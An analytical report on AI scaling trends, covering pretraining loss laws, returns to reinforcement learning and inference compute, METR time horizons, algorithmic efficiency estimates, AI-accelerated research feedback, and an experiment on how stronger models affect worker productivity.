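With the corrected exponent, 44% of the reducible loss remains after a 98-fold increase in compute (98^(−0.178)), and 24% remains after a 3,125-fold increase. The next table shows the results of the whole formula for a model that starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, if all the compute goes to pretraining with the best split between parameters and data.

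| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.047 | 1.864 | – |
| 98x: 4.9 × 10²⁸ | 0.021 | 1.838 | 56% |
| 3,125x: 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 0.011 | 1.828 | 76% |

Even in the last row, total loss falls by less than 2%, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 15.5% to 16.1%. The first 98x increase in compute accounts for nearly three-quarters of that improvement. Judged by loss alone, slower compute growth would reduce the improvement much less than the difference between 98x and 3,125x suggests.

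The original exponent gives similar reductions, 51% and 71%. The absolute figures are much less certain. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, while the formula's best model at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 2.3 trillion. The standard error of E is 0.03, more than half of the reducible loss estimated to remain at the start. The fit therefore cannot show how close today's models are to the limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because its slope can differ between experimental settings.

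The formula would overestimate performance if training text were scarce, because it has no term for overfitting. A model overfits when it sees the same data too often and learns details that don't help it with new text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, and its formula gave the best predictions in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which take no difficult skill to predict. Only a few depend on arithmetic, for example, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them well. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses this example to explain how a very small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. Loss can also fall because a model has become better at predicting things that nobody would pay for.

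Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but their scores do not rise steadily with compute. Gundlach and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with scores rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. While models are guessing, nobody can say how much more compute they need before they start to improve. Epoch AI finds that once a model has some success at a task, more compute usually improves its score predictably.

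Training compute statistically accounts for 45% of the variation between models' scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions (R-squared of 0.45). The rest comes from differences in methods, data and other factors. The 45% figure may overstate the effect of compute itself, since newer models tend to be trained with both more compute and better methods.

GPT-4.5 became a test of whether larger models still improved as expected. Journalists, citing researchers at leading companies, had reported that gains from scale were disappointing. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 26% higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Across many models, scores on the two tests had recently risen by 14% and 19% for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-4.5's gains roughly matched this trend.

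The result looks better under Epoch AI's estimates, which put GPT-4.5 at about 5.5 times the compute of GPT-4o. For that increase, the trend predicts gains of only about 10% and 14%. But Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores, so the comparison is partly circular, and GPT-4.5 may also have benefited from better methods. The available evidence contradicts the claim that pretraining had stopped working, but it doesn't show whether the gain was worth the cost, and it is reasonable to be disappointed about that.

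### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers favors the attempts that beat the model's average on the same problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 16 attempts per mathematics problem and measured how the share of correct answers, R, changed with reinforcement learning compute, C. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

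R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

R₀ is the share before training, M is the highest share the method can reach, C_mid is the compute that delivers half the total gain, and b controls how steep the curve is. If b is 1, ten times C_mid delivers 91% of the gain and a hundred times delivers 99%. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless something raises M.

In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. They also found that M depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A better pretrained model also helps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model in the same study matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

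However, a doubling of compute is much smaller than a 98x increase. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Its data fit two formulas almost equally well: the S-shaped curve, and one in which every tenfold increase in compute improves performance by the same amount. The two have very different implications for the next five years because only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling. That ceiling is for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and developers keep changing both.

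### Returns to inference compute

Inference compute is the compute a model uses to answer a question. A developer can increase it by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning, or by sampling many answers and choosing the best. Unlike training compute, it has to be paid for again with every use.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning and inference both need large increases in compute to keep improving models. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Results for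 o3, the successor to o1, roughly fit this pattern.

Ord combines this with two earlier estimates of how inference compares with pretraining:

| Gain to be matched | Inference compute needed | Reinforcement learning compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100x more inference | 100x | 10,000x |
| 100x more pretraining | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

This is because reinforcement learning provides very little information. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pretraining.

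Developers could still increase reinforcement learning compute enormously because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of the pretraining budget, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once it equals pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5x. Ord interprets an xAI chart as showing that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, although Epoch AI's estimates suggest that reinforcement learning was at most about 30% of the model's total. In late 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before reinforcement learning could no longer grow much without greatly increasing total training compute. After that, developers would depend mostly on longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every answer.

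Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra inference is often more efficient than extra reinforcement learning, but argues that the cost burden is short-lived. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly 5 to 10x a year as chips improve, smaller models learn from larger ones and models reason more concisely. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, another needed 5 million to do the same, at about a third of the cost. At 10x a year, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

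The same reply questions the 10,000x figure, which comes from a few points on charts without absolute numbers. Reinforcement learning methods have probably also improved since o1. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common alternative. These are good reasons to distrust the exact exchange rates, but Ord's point about budgets still holds, because reinforcement learning compute can no longer grow a thousandfold without multiplying total training compute by hundreds.

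### Why training and inference budgets grow together

A better-trained model needs less inference compute to produce work of the same quality. Epoch AI expresses the relationship as:

output ∝ I × T^c

Here I is inference compute and T is training compute. Output is proportional to I because a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model. One order of magnitude of training compute can replace c orders of magnitude of inference compute. Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

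If a company divides a fixed total between the two budgets, output is highest when training receives a share of c / (1 + c). That share is half if c is 1, and still a sixth if c is only 0.2. The best shares do not depend on the total, so both budgets should grow at the same rate. If c is 1 and both budgets double, output rises fourfold.

For example, a company that uses 100 units of compute for inference and 1 for training could get the same output from 10 units of each, a total of 20 instead of 101. Reported figures loosely fit this even split, with inference receiving 60 to 80% of compute. However, training and inference compute can usually be traded for each other over only a few orders of magnitude. The formula also describes only how much work a company gets from its models, so it cannot be used to predict when they will manage a task they can't do today with any amount of inference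 compute.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete. It estimates how long the tasks take skilled people and how the model's success rate changes with task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds on half the tasks. A one-hour horizon refers to an hour of human work, which the model may finish much sooner.

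| Model | Release or evaluation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Two months later, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months.

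A five-year extrapolation depends heavily on which doubling time is used. At seven months per doubling, a 16-hour horizon grows 380x, to about three years of full-time work. At four months, it grows about 33,000x, to more than 250 years. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so neither projection starts from a firmly measured value. The tasks also come mainly from software, where results are easier to check than in most office work.

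Most jobs require succeeding more than half the time. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and the AI has the same small chance of a fatal error at each one. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is then ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of its 50% horizon. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. If horizons double every four months, AI reaches 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about half a year after it reaches 50%, and 99% reliability about two years after. Real AI systems may behave differently, since they can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

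In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates until 2025, they infer that the two growth rates are proportional. For example, if total research compute grew 2.5x a year instead of 5x, a four-month doubling time for the horizon would lengthen to seven months.

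As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R-squared of 0.91 across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend leveled off somewhat for the largest models, but part of this flattening disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how efficiently each developer had used its compute.

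They then applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The model predicts a 50% horizon of one month of work in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend, and an 80% horizon of the same length seven years later than that trend implies. These dates already look late, since a four-month doubling time would bring the 50% milestone in 2027. Horizons recently began growing almost twice as fast without a comparable acceleration in the measured growth of training compute, so the relationship between the two is less stable than the forecast assumes. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are likely reasons. The model also excludes the possibility that AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress without more compute.

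### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it can still measure progress after models have mastered any one test. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scores 167. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

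The index has risen steadily while compute has grown exponentially. If all the recent gain came from compute growing 5x a year, each tenfold increase in compute would add 20 points, and growth of 2.5x a year would add 8 points a year. This probably overstates the effect of compute, since reasoning and better methods also contributed. A point on the index has no fixed economic value. A rise from 150 to 164 could open up a large market or mostly improve answers to questions that customers rarely ask.

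The difference between 14 and 6 points helps explain the argument over GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model. Larger pretraining runs could continue to produce the expected gains, and the resulting models could still look disappointing next to reasoning models, which improved more than twice as fast.

### Diminishing returns

Gundlach and colleagues make the case that spending ever more on compute will bring ever smaller advantages. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6x a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Cheaper chips and better algorithms multiply the effective compute of both by about 3.9 each year. Loss follows a version of the Chinchilla formula:

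L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

At first the leader pulls ahead. But both models approach the same minimum loss, so the leader's loss eventually has little room left to fall while the meek model's still falls quickly. With these values, which include the exponent from the original Chinchilla constants, the difference in loss peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks. The corrected exponent moves the peak to 2.9 years, and an exponent close to the one Kaplan and colleagues found moves it to about ten years.

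The evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that, at a fixed price per token, cheap models were catching up with the best ones on a leaderboard. When they used parameter count as a rough measure of training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

Even if the argument is right, it bears more on competition than on economic change. The meek model catches up because it improves, and firms could gain a great deal from capable models that cost almost nothing. The argument does imply a weaker link between the size of the largest training run and its effects, since stopping the growth of investment after five years hardly changes the loss in the same theoretical model.

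Gundlach and colleagues also note that their conclusion could fail because it assumes that models keep learning to predict the same body of human text. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can teach a model skills that this text doesn't contain. Small differences in performance can also decide a contest, as when a slightly faster runner wins most races.

Small improvements can also be valuable because they compound over long tasks. A model with a 90% success rate per step completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. For low error rates, the number of steps a model can complete with 50% reliability is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles that number, even when the improvement on any single step is barely noticeable.

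This effect alone is too small to explain METR's results. If the error rate fell in proportion to reducible loss, 3,125 times the compute would lengthen the time horizon only 4.2x. At 5x a year, compute takes five years to grow that much, and a horizon that doubles every seven months lengthens 380x in that time. Extrapolating loss would have badly underestimated the growth in the horizon, most of which must have come from changes that the scaling law for pretraining does not describe.

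## How better algorithms add to compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match last year's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁶ FLOP, or use the same compute as last year and get a better model than the old methods would have produced. Better training data also counts towards the gain, so Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), prefers the term "software progress".

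Forecasters combine the two sources of improvement into one number:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year

If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. After two years, the largest run uses 25 times as many operations as the largest run at the start, but achieves a result that would have taken 225 times as many with the original methods. Over five years, effective compute grows about 760,000x, which is 3,125x from compute multiplied by 243x from efficiency.

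*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a third factor, improvements made after pretraining. It multiplies 4.5x a year in compute by 3x in pretraining efficiency and 3x for these later improvements, to get more than 30x a year. The figure for later improvements is an informal estimate from Anthropic, and Epoch AI notes that the company gave no reasoning for it. Some newer efficiency estimates already include part of the gains made after pretraining, so multiplying them by another 3x would count some progress twice.

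### Estimates of the efficiency gain

The most widely used figure, about 3x a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating pretraining performance to model size, data and date. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 64x. The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. In the Epoch AI post, Ho concedes that this objection is potentially devastating to his own paper.

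Two other figures are close to 3x. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5 to 10x a year. The figure drops to about 3x after counting only open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and dividing out cheaper hardware. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4x in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The price data cover running models rather than training them, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears.

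Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure of performance. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, because the models in each family share methods. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the best ones. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

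The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. Across all three families, the uncertainty range is 1x to 50x. These multipliers exaggerate the disagreement because when k is low, compute adds little capability, and matching the same improvement in methods takes a much larger increase in compute. Measured in capability, better methods add 0.26 units a year by the Llama 2 figures and 0.40 by the Llama 3.1 figures. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, so by the central estimate, better methods account for slightly more than half of their progress.

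The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. It takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. Across several capability levels, the median gain was 16x a year and the weighted average was about 60x. Taking other studies into account, it forecasts a gain of about 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

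Catch-up progress means reaching an existing capability with less compute, which is easier than creating a new capability. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Extrapolating from a few models can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

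| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x | 243x |
| Ho and colleagues | Best models on many benchmarks | 6x | 1–50x | 7,800x |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities | 20x | 2–200x | 3.2 million x |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10x | 2–50x | 100,000x |

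An efficiency gain of 2x a year compounds to 32x over five years, while 10x a year compounds to 100,000x, a difference of about 3,000-fold. The difference between compute growth of 2.5x and 5x a year is 32-fold over the same period. A forecast stated in effective compute therefore depends more on the efficiency estimate, its least certain input, than on the measured trend in training compute. The forecast also needs to take k from the same source as its efficiency estimate, because combining a high efficiency gain from one study with a strong effect of compute from another would predict faster progress than either study found.

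### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of any size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with innovations removed one at a time and measuring how much more compute they needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations each improved efficiency by less than 2x. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7x improvement over an LSTM, an older design, but using all the innovations together gave only 7.9x.

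Unlike the smaller changes, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency more at higher levels of compute. A Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a better level that took more compute to reach. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes this kind of progress as an increase in the exponent of the scaling law, which makes the efficiency multiplier grow with compute.

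Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the compute of notable models in 2023 and estimate that switching to Transformers improved efficiency by 352x. They attribute another 3.7x to the Chinchilla recipe for balancing model size and data, which also matters more for larger runs. Everything else contributes about 2.6x. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 is roughly 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be as little as 20x, less than the 32x improvement in hardware over ten years.

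If they are right, measured efficiency can keep rising after researchers stop finding anything new. Suppose developers add a mixture-of-experts design to their Transformers and then train ever larger models. Efficiency rises by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the models are getting larger, but stays at 2x compared with an ordinary Transformer.

This also means that slower compute growth could slow efficiency growth. In the most extreme case, efficiency grew 3x a year only because compute grew 5x, and efficiency would be proportional to compute^0.68, since 5^0.68 is about 3. The table compares this case with the usual assumption that efficiency grows 3x a year regardless of compute growth.

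| Growth in training compute | Five-year growth in effective compute, efficiency independent of scale | Five-year growth in effective compute, efficiency fully dependent on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 760,000x | 760,000x |
| 2.5x a year | 24,000x | 2,200x |
| None | 243x | None |

The truth probably lies between the two columns, but the experiments cannot show where. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The researchers also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if tuned as carefully as Transformers.

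Better data could be another large source of progress, and it may depend less on scale. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to explain by the differences in their algorithms alone. Over that period, developers replaced raw web text with filtered and model-generated data aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms would. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. If data explains most of the progress, the gains must therefore come largely from newer methods, such as generating training data.

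Developers may also have found scale-dependent algorithms because they were looking for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have more reason to develop methods that improve small training runs. In that case, past experience would overstate how much a compute shortage slows efficiency gains.

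### A model of compute, algorithms and time horizons

Compute can also affect efficiency through research, because developers test new methods by training models. Whitfill and colleagues include this effect in their forecast of METR's time horizon. The derivation has four steps:

1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute.
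2. Efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is the compute used for experiments. More experiments speed up progress, and each further gain is harder to find.
3. If E grows steadily, efficiency settles at the growth rate where these two effects cancel. Its growth rate is then λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If developers keep the same split between experiments and training, E and C grow at the same rate g. The growth rate of the time horizon is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

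All growth rates here are logarithmic. The parameter γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Together, these values put the horizon's growth rate at about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute grows 4x a year, the horizon grows 3.4x (4^0.89) a year, doubling about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes about 14 months to double.

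The comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models tests whether γ is constant. The largest models fell somewhat below the straight line that a constant γ implies, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same data, which was too little data for the largest model. Counting only the compute an ideally balanced model would have needed for the same loss raised the R-squared from 0.91 to 0.95. The evidence covers only two model families, and the researchers inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them on METR's tasks.

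If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projected, the forecast date for AI completing one-month tasks at 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. Milestones for longer tasks or higher reliability are delayed more, because AI reaches them later, when compute is already growing slowly.

Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halves but hiring continues as before, growth in the horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The flattening among the largest models could matter much more. Allowing γ to decline with scale increased the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

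### How the model has fared since 2025

The ratio between the two growth rates has not stayed constant. Later estimates suggest that the horizon doubles every four months, which is 8x growth a year. With a ratio of 0.89, research and training compute would have to grow more than 10x a year to produce this, but OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4x. Alternatively, if γ is still 0.45 and training compute grew 5x, efficiency must have improved about 20x a year. That is far above the 3.5x that Whitfill and colleagues inferred from earlier data, but within the range of the higher estimates above.

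Scores on other benchmarks also began to rise faster. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. Their detection method is not very reliable, since it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, but METR's separate data also suggest an acceleration.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute. If 80,000 Hours is right that reinforcement learning already uses most training compute, the slowdown should be starting about now. The ECI showed no sign of a slowdown up to September 2026, and METR's tasks are too short to show whether one has begun.

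Even if the proportional relationship returns, AI will probably reach one-month tasks before 2033. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. Reaching a month of work, or about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, that would happen in about March 2028, around the time the projected slowdown in compute begins. The forecast's rule for how compute affects growth may still be useful, but the forecast starts from an outdated horizon.

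The compute projection is also from 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute was on course to triple in 2026, and Anthropic has signed far larger contracts since the forecast came out. Both facts are consistent with a slowdown that starts in 2028, but if OpenAI now plans faster growth for the years after that, the same model would predict shorter delays.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues leave research labor out of their main model, so it omits a feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which speeds up research further. If such a loop became strong enough, progress could accelerate without growth in compute, and the compute trend would become a poor guide to the next five years.

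AI developers have begun to publish measurements of how much AI contributes to their work, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collect:

- At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about 8x between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time.
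- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

All three figures suggest rapid adoption, but none measures how much research has sped up. More code may not lead to more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures an input to research.

Anthropic also asked its staff how much more productive Claude made them. The median answer was 2x for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the average was 4x for Mythos Preview. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts these numbers because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated their gains from AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates the true increase in labor productivity at about 1.6x.

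Research speeds up less than labor productivity does because it also needs compute. Suppose research output is proportional to labor^s × compute^(1 − s). One estimate for OpenAI puts s at 0.67, but salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which suggests a lower value. If labor becomes 1.6 times as productive and compute is unchanged, research output rises by 17% when s is a third and by 37% when s is 0.67. If labor becomes 4 times as productive, the gains are about 60% and 150%.

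Cunningham and colleagues ask when the feedback would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because new ideas could become harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

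return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3x a year. They estimate the third at 6.5, meaning that capability rises by 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The second number must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

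Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, but because further gains are harder to find, research effort also has to double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The more capable AI supplies this extra effort if each point raises research effort by about 15%. At 9% per point, research effort rises by only about half, and progress slows.

Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from a time when studies had not clearly found any productivity gain. Spreading Anthropic's reported 4x gain over those 16 points gives the 9%. If the true gain was 1.6x, the same calculation gives 3% per point.

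The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on the share of the ECI's rise that comes from better algorithms. In their calibration, better algorithms add 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7, points a year. This is half of the index's recent annual rise of 14 points, in line with the split that Ho and colleagues found. If better algorithms had produced all 14 points, the threshold would fall to about 8%, slightly below the 9% estimate. If Greenblatt is right about productivity, the gain per point is below both thresholds, and feedback is not yet self-sustaining. If Anthropic's survey is right, feedback is not yet self-sustaining at the 15% threshold, but it is at 8%.

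Both productivity estimates are also averages over more than a year. Acceleration depends on the gain from the next improvement in capability, and Anthropic's surveys suggest that this gain is growing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Limits to the feedback

AI may speed up only some parts of research, in which case progress could accelerate briefly and then stall. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half of the compute. If AI made one part need almost no compute but could not improve the other, overall efficiency would only double. Some gains are also limited by hardware. Code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can never run more than twice as fast on that chip.

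METR saw diminishing returns when it had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed from human contributors cost about $2,500, and the humans' returns fell much more slowly. The experiment covers one optimization task, but the task gives clear feedback, so AI should do well at it.

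Experiments could be the tightest limit. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, so developers need large training runs to find out which work. A thousand more AI researchers could propose more ideas, but they wouldn't add the chips needed to test them. In the formula above, extra labor always helps because it can partly replace compute. If research instead needed labor and experiments in fixed proportions, extra labor would add nothing once the chips were fully used. A 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labor can replace compute, but its results were inconclusive.

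AI systems that do research might reduce the need for large experiments by choosing tests better or finding methods that work in small runs. They could also improve training data and design better tasks for reinforcement learning, where progress may depend less on the size of the training run. However, running these systems also takes compute. When OpenAI devotes a larger share of its research compute to coding models, a smaller share is left for experiments, so more AI labor can worsen the shortage of compute for experiments unless total research compute keeps growing.

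## How stronger models change the output of workers and firms

Most studies of AI at work compare people who have a particular tool with people who don't, which shows whether the tool helps but not how much more a better model would help. To measure that, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to a group without AI.

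### An experiment with 13 models

Participants did tasks from their own profession, such as interpreting a statistical test, assessing vendor contracts or correcting a junior analyst's report. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali paid $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it at least 5 out of 7, so participants had reason to work both quickly and well.

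People with any of the models received grades about 0.6 points higher than people without AI. Merali also reports that AI raised their basic earnings per minute by 81%, but that percentage is relative to a regression constant that describes only one combination of profession and task. Relative to the average for everyone without AI, the gain is 57%. Even the 57% figure depends heavily on a few people who finished very fast, since average time per task fell by only 6%, which could easily be chance.

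More relevant to the compute trend is the comparison between models. Merali reports that a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per task by 6.3%, and that a year of model progress cut it by 8%. Compute grew about 6.1x a year across the models in the sample. In natural logarithms, its yearly contribution is:

0.0608 × log₁₀(6.1) ≈ 0.048

Merali attributes 56% of the total yearly fall of 0.083 to compute and 44% to better algorithms. However, dividing the compute portion by the total gives 58%, which also appears in the paper's discussion.

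The estimated effect of compute is imprecise. Its standard error is almost as large as the estimate (p = 0.31), and the 95% interval for a tenfold increase in compute runs from 16% less time per task to 6% more. Strictly, the coefficient of 0.0608 means that a tenfold increase cuts time per task by 5.9%. The 6.3% figure is how much longer a task would take with a tenth of the compute.

The 8% is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it partly reflects the benefit of having any AI at all, not just a better model. Merali included the people without AI, about a third of the sample, and treated them as if they had a model from November 2022. With this group included, grades on tasks that didn't need tools rise by 0.38 points per year of model progress, but among people who had AI, grades do not rise with compute.

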